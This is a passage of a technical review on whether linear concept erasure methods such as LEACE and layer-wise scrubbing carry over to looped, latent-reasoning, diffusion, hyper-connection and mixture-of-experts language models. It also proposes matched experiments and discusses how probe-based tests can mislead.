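| Huginn, last stretch only | 17 of 28 correct | 0 of 28 correct |
| Huginn, all three stretches | 17 of 28 correct | 1 of 28 correct |

Removing one direction from Ouro's second loop changed no answers, because the later loops restored the concept. Extending the edit to the later loops left 71% of answers correct, about the same as the 72% in Qwen. Removing an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer in any of the three models.

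The ten-direction result is harder to interpret. For each layer and token, the researchers chose the ten directions that made up as much of the state as possible, so the edit removed much more than one concept. Removing ten random word directions left 87–97% of answers intact, but those directions probably made up far less of the state, the same weakness as in the random control for scrubbing. The experiment shows that Ouro's later loops can't repair everything, but not how many directions a single concept occupies.

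A related experiment swapped one concept for another, such as one country for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Editing loops 2 to 4 of Ouro changed 38% of answers, close to the 42% in Qwen. Editing loop 2 alone changed 21%. In the failed cases, the new answer rose to a median rank of 7 among all tokens, then fell to 44 by the last loop while the old answer returned to first place.

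Editing only the last loop changed just 25% of answers. No later loop could undo the edit, but the old answer already ranked first when the loop began. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of their eight models, 76–89% of generated tokens had reached their final value after the first iteration. An edit to a looped model apparently has to start early and continue to the end, as concept scrubbing does.

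In Huginn, the prompt restores the content. Wang and Reid replaced the prompt's encoding with that of a slightly different prompt partway through the loop. The model's answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began after 12 of the 16 iterations. They concluded that the state retains information from only about the last two iterations and that the model keeps recomputing the rest from the prompt.

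This determines where an eraser would have to act. Huginn combines the state h and the prompt encoding e with a linear map, so the vector that enters the loop is $Ah + Be$, and

$\mathrm{Cov}(Ah + Be,\, Z) = A\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z) + B\,\mathrm{Cov}(e, Z)$.

If LEACE has guarded only the state, the first term is zero, but the second brings the concept back in every iteration. If LEACE has guarded both the state and e, their sum is guarded too. Because e stays the same throughout the loop, it would need only one edit. The repeated layers could still rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces in e, so the states inside the loop would need edits as well.

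Ouro's loops also change how the model encodes a concept. Wang and Reid used the riddle "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot", which requires the model to infer Italy. The concept was present in both the second and third loops, but the average linear map between them lost it. They attribute this to the training at the end of each loop, where the model converts its conclusions into a form suited to the output layer and the next loop converts them back nonlinearly. A concept may therefore be linear within each loop but lie in a different direction from loop to loop. Fitting a separate edit for each loop would handle that, but reusing one edit in every loop would be risky.

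None of these experiments used LEACE. The directions came from derivatives, not from differences between class means, so removing them didn't guarantee that linear probes would fail. A search of preprints found no test of LEACE on a looped or latent-reasoning language model.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model that reasons in words has to turn each step into a token before using it in the next. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead feeds the final hidden state back as the next input vector and produces words only when the reasoning is finished. The vectors it feeds back are called latent thoughts.

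The change weakens the softmax explanation for linearity, because the latent thoughts don't pass through an output layer and training affects them only through the words that follow. The argument about weight matrices still applies, since a latent thought enters the first layer just as a word vector does. Some successors change the training pressure further. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes LaDiR, which learns to compress written reasoning into blocks of vectors and then generates such blocks by gradually removing noise. The structure of these blocks depends partly on the compression network.

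There is a theoretical reason to expect some latent thoughts to be linear. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) discusses an analysis of how Coconut could search a graph. After i steps, the latent thought would be the average of the vectors for all nodes that the model can reach in i steps. With three such nodes, it would be

$\tfrac{1}{3}(e_a + e_b + e_c)$.

This is a sum with one fixed vector per node, as the linear representation hypothesis requires, although each node's share shrinks as more nodes become reachable. If the node vectors are linearly independent, an affine edit can remove one node from the search and keep the rest.

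Researchers disagree about whether trained models work this way. The same paper found that Coconut can solve ProsQA, a graph-search task on which Hao and colleagues had tested it, without its latent thoughts. It also cites a concurrent study in which models trained on latent reasoning from scratch searched the graph in parallel, while models fine-tuned for it did not. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that Coconut's latent thoughts lie far from the word vectors and that disturbing these thoughts hardly affects the answer. It concludes that they serve mainly as placeholders.

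*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about this kind of model. The study used probes to find directions for reasoning steps in the latent thoughts, then edited the stored vectors along those directions, which improved the models' reasoning without retraining. That would be hard to explain if the vectors were just placeholders. The studies may disagree because they used different models or tasks, or because a random disturbance misses the few directions that matter.

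The disagreement affects what an erasure experiment could show. If a model doesn't use its latent thoughts, erasing a concept from them will leave the answer unchanged, no matter how the vectors encode the concept. An unchanged answer would therefore be evidence of a nonlinear code only if the model fails without its latent thoughts.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model generates text by starting with a fully masked sequence, predicting all the missing tokens at once, keeping some of the predictions and repeating. LLaDA (2025) does this with an ordinary transformer, except that each token can attend to the text on both sides. According to *Retrofitting Linear Attention into Diffusion Language Models* (2026), masking is now the dominant form of diffusion for large language models.

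This design keeps nearly all the proposed causes of linearity, including the softmax output, the residual stream and the statistics of text. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) notes that the training is almost the same as BERT's, except that the share of masked tokens varies at random. Most of the early erasure experiments used BERT, so their evidence comes from a closely related model.

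Diffusion models add a new difficulty because their representations change as they fill in masked tokens. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) trained linear probes on the last layer of LLaDA-8B while it filled in Wikipedia text over 32 steps. The table shows the probes' percentage accuracy at masked positions, averaged over three runs.

| Property of the missing word | First step | Last step |
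|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9 | 60.2 |
| Broad semantic category | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Exact token | 13.4 | 15.5 |

Lu used the same probe at every step. Training a separate probe for each step did not improve accuracy at the last step, which was 58.6% for part of speech and 14.6% for the exact token. At least some directions for part of speech therefore stay the same throughout generation. The test covered an easy range, because the texts started with only 40% of their tokens masked.

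A single edit can fail even when a single probe works at every step. As an artificial example, suppose the difference between the mean vectors of nouns and verbs is (1, 1) in the first half of the steps and (1, −1) in the second half. A probe that reads the first coordinate works throughout. Averaged over all steps, the difference is (1, 0), so LEACE removes only the first coordinate. The second coordinate still separates nouns from verbs at any given step. Its sign flips between the two halves, but the network can use the number of masks in its input to determine which half it is in. Fitting a separate edit for each range of masking rates would remove this remaining difference.

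Other researchers also account for the masking rate. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for four diffusion language models on activations from all masking rates, because activations vary with the rate. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained separate autoencoders for masked and unmasked positions. *ILRR* (2026) steers a text towards a reference text. It masks the reference again at every step so that both texts have the same masking rate when it compares their activations.

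*Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on LLaDA with 10%, 50% and 90% of tokens masked. States with fewer masks were easier to decode with both kinds of probe. If heavily masked states stored the probed properties nonlinearly, one might expect the nonlinear probe to do better on them than on states with fewer masks. The researchers explicitly decline to claim that heavily masked states store the properties nonlinearly, but they describe the experiment as a small check.

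Diffusion has one advantage over recurrence for erasure. LLaDA processes the whole sequence from scratch at each step and passes only the chosen tokens to the next, so a concept cannot survive in a hidden memory that the edit missed. The concept can still reach later steps through those tokens, because the choice of a token can reveal a concept even when it is linearly guarded.

Lu's results indicate when such choices matter. He re-masked 20% of the tokens at different steps and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by about one point when he did this at the start and by about 11 points when he did it near the middle, with almost all of the loss at the positions he had masked. This tested sensitivity to missing tokens, not to a missing concept. None of the studies described here, including Lu's, erased a concept from a diffusion language model.

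### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections change the residual stream itself. The model keeps n parallel streams $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in place of one. Each layer F reads a weighted sum of them and writes its output back with different weights, while a matrix H mixes the streams:

$u = \sum_i a_i x_i$ and $x_i' = \sum_j H_{ij}\,x_j + b_i F(u)$.

*mHC* (2025) introduced a refinement called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, in which the entries of H are nonnegative and each row and column sums to 1. This keeps signals from growing as they pass through many layers. The method is already in use at large scale. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) studied it in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters.

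The constraint preserves an important property of the ordinary residual stream. Because the columns of H add up to 1, summing over the streams gives

$\sum_i x_i' = \sum_j x_j + \left(\sum_i b_i\right) F(u)$.

The sum of the streams behaves like a single residual stream to which each layer adds a multiple of its output. The extra streams also add dimensions for storing features, which reduces the pressure to pack them nonlinearly, although each layer still reads a vector of the original size.

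*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that existing interpretability tools assume a single residual stream. But trained models may use the extra streams less than the design allows. The DeepSeek study found that the mixing matrices stay close to the identity, which leaves the streams mostly separate. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder variant on all streams at once and assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest. At any layer, most features were in one dominant stream.

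Erasing a concept from only the dominant stream may leave a usable copy in another. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) summarizes experiments in which some streams strongly affected the output while others with similar contents were largely passive. A passive copy might have no effect until a later layer reads it.

Guarding every stream separately doesn't fully solve this problem either. If the reading weights $a_i$ were constants, the sum u would also be guarded, because its covariance with the concept would be a weighted sum of zeros. But the model computes these weights from its current input, so they can vary with the concept, as a query to a recurrent memory can. It is simpler to edit u, the vector each layer receives. This requires one edit of the usual size per layer, as in the original scrubbing experiments, and one more before the output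 layer. The streams would still contain the concept, but every layer's input would be edited first.

None of these studies tested erasure, and their evidence concerns where features are, not whether the model uses them linearly.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The residual stream is the same as in an ordinary transformer, so the arguments for linear features in the stream still apply. But each expert processes only part of the data.

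A single LEACE edit for the whole layer makes the class means equal across all tokens, but not necessarily across the tokens that go to a particular expert. If the surgeons and nurses from the earlier example went to different experts, each expert could still use gender.

Developers could fit a separate edit to each expert's inputs, though rare concepts might leave too few examples per expert. The router would still be a problem, because it computes linear scores and selects the highest, and that selection can depend on a linearly guarded concept. If texts about women go to one expert more often than texts about men do, the choice of expert reveals something about gender, however developers edit that expert's input.

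Features inside the experts of a mixture-of-experts model may be easier to isolate than those in ordinary layers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained probes on varying numbers of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often enough to come close to the best score, while ordinary models did much worse with one and needed several. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found cleaner features in mixtures of experts, but only in toy autoencoders with synthetic data, and it leaves open whether the result extends to large transformers.

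*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) builds this separation into the model. Each expert can write only multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The paper argues that each expert therefore has a single meaning, which researchers can read from the directions the router uses to select experts. Blocking an expert removes output along only one direction.

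Editing one expert removes only what that expert adds to the residual stream. Other experts, attention layers and earlier parts of the stream can still supply the same concept, so the method has no guarantee like LEACE's. A search for work on concept erasure in mixture-of-experts language models found no tests of a single edit for all tokens or of separate edits for each expert.

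## Experiments that would bear on the question

A similar experiment could provide the missing evidence for recurrent, looped, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models. Researchers would erase the same concepts from one of these models and a comparable transformer, then measure how much each model's behaviour depended on what the edits removed.

### A test for any architecture

1. Choose concepts from broad to narrow, such as part of speech, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and whether a medical note mentions a particular symptom. For each, pick a behaviour that should depend on it and several control concepts that the edit should preserve.
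2. Find a transformer of the same size, trained on the same text, that predicts text about equally well.
3. Split the labelled examples into three groups, one to fit the edits, one to train probes and one for testing. Use the same number of examples for both models.
4. Train linear and nonlinear probes at every layer, apply LEACE, and train new probes of both kinds on the edited vectors.
5. Scrub the concept from every layer's input and, where there is one, from the recurrent state.
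6. Measure the change in behaviour. Compare it with the change after removing equally many random directions, and after a random edit that removes as much variance as LEACE does.
7. Measure the damage to the control concepts.

Some of the concepts should have a natural "absent" value, as a symptom does, because *LIBERTy* considers erasure ill-defined for concepts without one. The control concepts should include some that hardly correlate with the target, to reveal general damage, and some that correlate strongly, to show how well the edit separates the target from related concepts. Avitan and colleagues used both kinds in their work on faces. When they erased "male", one of the closely related controls was "wearing lipstick", with a correlation of about 0.8.

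Scrubbing should edit the residual stream itself before each layer, but not what the last layer adds to it. The output layer is linear, so linearly erasing the concept from its input would largely prevent it from using the concept, whatever the rest of the network had computed. If the edits changed only the copy of the stream that each layer reads, the concept could still reach the output through the stream.

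For the last step, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* provides a simple measure of how much erasing one concept harms another:

$r = 1 - \dfrac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}}$.

Here m is the loss of the best constant guess minus the loss of a probe for the control concept. The value of r is 0 if the edit doesn't affect the control concept and 1 if the probe can no longer predict it at all.

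### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the concept is the grammatical number of the subject. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The control concept is the number of the other noun, "cabinet". The table shows three possible outcomes for a new model, using invented percentages. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Measurement | Linear signal used | Behaviour persists | Wide damage |
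|---|---|---|---|
| Verb accuracy, no edit | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Linear probe, no edit | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Linear probe after LEACE | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Nonlinear probe after LEACE | 56 | 89 | 57 |
| Verb accuracy after scrubbing | 54 | 91 | 58 |
| Verb accuracy, random edit of equal rank | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Verb accuracy, random edit of equal variance | 93 | 94 | 90 |
| Loss of control concept (r) | 4 | 3 | 45 |

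If the model uses the linear signal, scrubbing lowers verb accuracy by 41 points, while the random edit of equal variance lowers it by 2. The 39-point difference is most of the 45 points by which the model originally beat guessing. The control concept survives, so subject number is not hard to edit linearly in this model.

If the behaviour persists, the same subtraction leaves only 3 points. After the edit, a linear probe can no longer detect grammatical number, but the model still picks the right verb and a nonlinear probe still detects the number. This suggests a half-hidden feature. If the linear probe had also been at chance before the edit, the feature would be hidden. To check for a recomputed feature, researchers can train linear probes on each layer's input just before that layer's edit. If these probes keep detecting grammatical number after earlier edits removed it, the layers are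 rebuilding it.

A nonlinear edit such as MANCE could test whether the model uses the information the nonlinear probe finds. If verb accuracy then fell while the control concept remained intact, the model was probably using that information. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to interpret.

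In the last column, verb accuracy falls almost as far as in the first, but the control concept loses 45% of its signal. Subject number is entangled with other information, and losing that information may explain part of the fall in accuracy. A useful follow-up would use an edit like SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the control concept. If the random edit of equal variance had done as much harm as LEACE, the result would show only that the model tolerates large edits badly.

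If the new model keeps choosing the right verb after scrubbing and the matched transformer doesn't, the architecture is a plausible explanation. If both keep choosing it, the concept or the training text is a more likely cause. Several training runs of each design would be better than one, since closely related hybrid models can use their recurrent states differently.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

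The example summarizes each edit with several accuracies. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues define scores for comparing methods directly. The scores rely on validation probes, which are classifiers trained on unedited vectors from different examples than those used to fit the edit. For each vector, a validation probe gives a probability for every value of a concept.

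Completeness measures whether the edit had its intended effect on the target. If an edit should erase a concept with k values, the goal is for the probe to consider all values equally likely:

$C = 1 - \dfrac{k}{k-1}\, d(\hat p, u)$.

Here $\hat p$ contains the probe's probabilities after the edit, u gives every value the probability 1/k, and d is half the sum of the absolute differences. If an edit is instead meant to replace one value with another, completeness is the probability the probe gives the new value.

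Selectivity compares the probe's probabilities for a control concept before and after the edit:

$S = 1 - \dfrac{d(p_{\text{after}}, p_{\text{before}})}{m}$,

where m is the largest distance possible from $p_{\text{before}}$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $R = 2CS/(C+S)$. For example, if the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after erasure, the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2. With a selectivity of 0.8, reliability is 0.32, well below the ordinary average of 0.5. An edit that does almost nothing therefore can't score well just by being harmless.

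Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, using the grammatical number of the subject as the target and the number of another noun as the control. The table shows the scores of four of these methods at the last layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
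| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes each vector to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6% of the time, but with most AlterRep settings it chose the wrong one almost every time. FGSM shifts a vector so that a small neural network predicts the other grammatical number. Two similar methods each reached a reliability of 0.51.

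The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode task-relevant information less linearly in the earlier layers. These methods all replace a value rather than erase it. Both erasure methods tested were linear, and neither was LEACE, so the experiment doesn't show that nonlinear erasure would have worked better in the earlier layers. It also covered only one model and one task.

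The low scores for erasure may not mean that it failed. The researchers point out that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probe has never seen vectors like the erased ones. The completeness formula can also give a low score when the probe's predictions contain no information about the subject's number. Suppose that after LEACE the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "singular" for half of the sentences and to "plural" for the other half, regardless of the true number. Completeness is then only 0.2.

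A low score from a probe trained on the original vectors is still informative, because the frozen layers might respond to the edited vectors as that probe does, treating each subject as randomly singular or plural. But only probes trained on the edited vectors can show whether information about number remains, so the test should use both kinds.

### What later work adds

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. Its own method, HDMI, edits a vector without a probe, by moving it in the direction that most increases the desired word's score minus the original word's. At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' output vectors, so the edit is a form of linear steering.

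On the same kind of sentences about subject number, reliability at the last layer was:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| PGD (similar to FGSM) | 0.47 | 0.61 |

AlterRep did better than the gradient-based methods in Llama, as it had in BERT's last layers, but worse in Pythia 70M. The probes that guide these methods were only about 70% accurate on some Pythia tasks, so the reversal may be due to poor probes rather than different representations. We can't tell from these experiments whether the pattern across layers also holds in a larger model, and they didn't include erasure.

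*MUtE* (2026) derives erasure functions that come with a matching rule for changing a concept's value. It reports that many concepts in modern language models appear as rigid shifts in location. If this were exactly true of a concept, the vectors of its classes would have the same distribution apart from their means. LEACE would then make the distributions identical, and no classifier, even a nonlinear one, could recover the concept. So if a nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept after an accurately fitted LEACE edit, the concept is more than a shift.

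### How the test could mislead

A powerful probe can learn to predict a label that the model doesn't encode in any useful way. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the colours of objects from the vectors of six models. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the figure was 88–99% on a control task designed to show what the probe could learn by itself. Without that control, the researchers would have concluded that the models encoded the colours. A weak probe can miss a label that the model does encode, so it helps to try probes of several sizes, including one close in size to the model's next layer.

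Experiments also need to compare linear and nonlinear probes after the edit, not just before it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical errors by language models and found that nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones. The largest gain, in predicting whether an answer was correct, was from 0.720 to 0.734 AUROC. But a feature with both a linear and a nonlinear copy would give a similar result, since the nonlinear copy adds little when the linear one is available. LEACE removes the linear copy, so nonlinear probes trained after the edit can show whether a nonlinear copy remains.

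The first models of a new architecture are often small, and a model with too few dimensions may use nonlinear codes that a larger one would not need, as some of the GRUs did. Researchers should therefore test several widths and compare each with a transformer of the same width. They should vary the size of the recurrent state separately, because a wide residual stream doesn't make up for a recurrent state that is too small.

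Edited vectors can also be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Avitan and colleagues estimated that, for sycophancy data, natural vectors vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions, although the full vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Comparing erasure with replacement could help show whether unusual vectors cause the damage. If changing grammatical number from singular to plural makes the model write "are" and leaves the rest of its text intact, but erasing grammatical number ruins the text, the damage probably comes from the unusual vectors rather than from the loss of grammatical number.

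Later layers may also restore what the edit removed. Simai and colleagues edited the last layer of a language model partly because attention undoes some of an edit to an earlier layer by drawing on tokens the edit didn't change. The test should therefore edit every token that could contain the concept, starting with the first.

Finally, steering can succeed even when researchers can't find the information with linear decoders. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, *Steerable but Not Decodable* could steer the model towards the right answer but couldn't read that answer from the unsteered vectors with either of two simple decoders. A neural network could read it in five of these cases, which the paper attributes to nonlinear encoding. But the better of the simple decoders could only rescale and shift each entry of the vector, so an ordinary linear probe might have found some of those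 answers too. Either way, adding a vector can trigger a behaviour without removing the information that normally causes it.

### Trends in size, training and architecture

Results from one model may not apply to future models, which will probably be larger and trained for longer. If larger models showed steadily more nonlinear leakage and increasingly kept their behaviour after scrubbing, linear erasure would become less useful even without a new architecture.

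Avitan and colleagues report leakage for a series of models. The table shows by how many percentage points a small neural network's accuracy exceeded the majority rate after LEACE, at each model's middle layer.

| Model | Gender | Safety | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 17.0 | 24.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.8 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.9 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
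| Gemma 3 4B | 16.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 17.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 | 32.7 | 34.5 |

Gender leakage rises with model size in Qwen2.5 but not in Gemma 3, and safety leakage doesn't rise steadily in either family. Leakage can differ more between families than between sizes. For example, Llama 3.2 3B leaks about twice as much about gender as the slightly larger Gemma 3 4B. All these models are transformers, so architecture type alone can't explain such differences.

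Some of the zeros look suspicious. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, the probe's accuracy exactly equals the majority rate, so the probe may have learned nothing in its 200 training steps. The measured accuracy on professions also rose by 3.5 points after LEACE, although the edit can't add information about professions. This suggests the probe training was unreliable. The number of examples also stayed at 7,200 while the vectors grew from 896 to 5,376 entries, which makes both the edit and the probe harder to fit in larger models.

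In the part-of-speech scrubbing experiment, LLaMA's 7B, 13B and 30B models lost 47%, 53% and 59% of their advantage over a unigram model. Taken at face value, the larger models depended more on the linear signal. But they also have more layers, so scrubbing edited them more often, which may explain part of the trend.

Differences in sample size can also create a false trend. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tried to predict from linear directions when a model would give in to a user's pushback. In the Qwen family, the score was flat up to 3B parameters, then jumped to 0.778 at 7B and fell to 0.720 at 14B. The 14B model gave in least often, which left only 61 matched questions for fitting the direction, compared with 75 for the 7B model. The researchers therefore don't treat the fall as evidence about the model's representations.

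To test how training length affects leakage, LEACE and a nonlinear probe could be run on the saved Pythia checkpoints used in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026). That paper found that linear probes on the 1.4B model became steadily better over training at reading which items in a prompt belong together. On one measure, the 160M and 410M models showed no clear trend. These results are evidence about linear accessibility, not leakage. Comparing model sizes needs more care because the models are not matched in loss or compute, as *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes. That study also leaves out Pythia 1B, partly because it was trained in a different number format from the others.

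Researchers could compare architectures using existing models, such as the matched Mamba and BTLM models that Paulo and colleagues steered and probed, and the Mamba and RWKV models trained on the Pile, the text collection also used for Pythia. They could measure leakage and the effects of scrubbing in the same models.

Comparing architectures trained on the same text to equal loss could help separate the explanations for linearity. If architectures with different internal connections leaked different amounts of a concept after linear erasure, this would support the view that linear features depend on the architecture. If leakage instead depended on how often the concept appears in the text, and did so equally in every architecture, the training data would be the better explanation.
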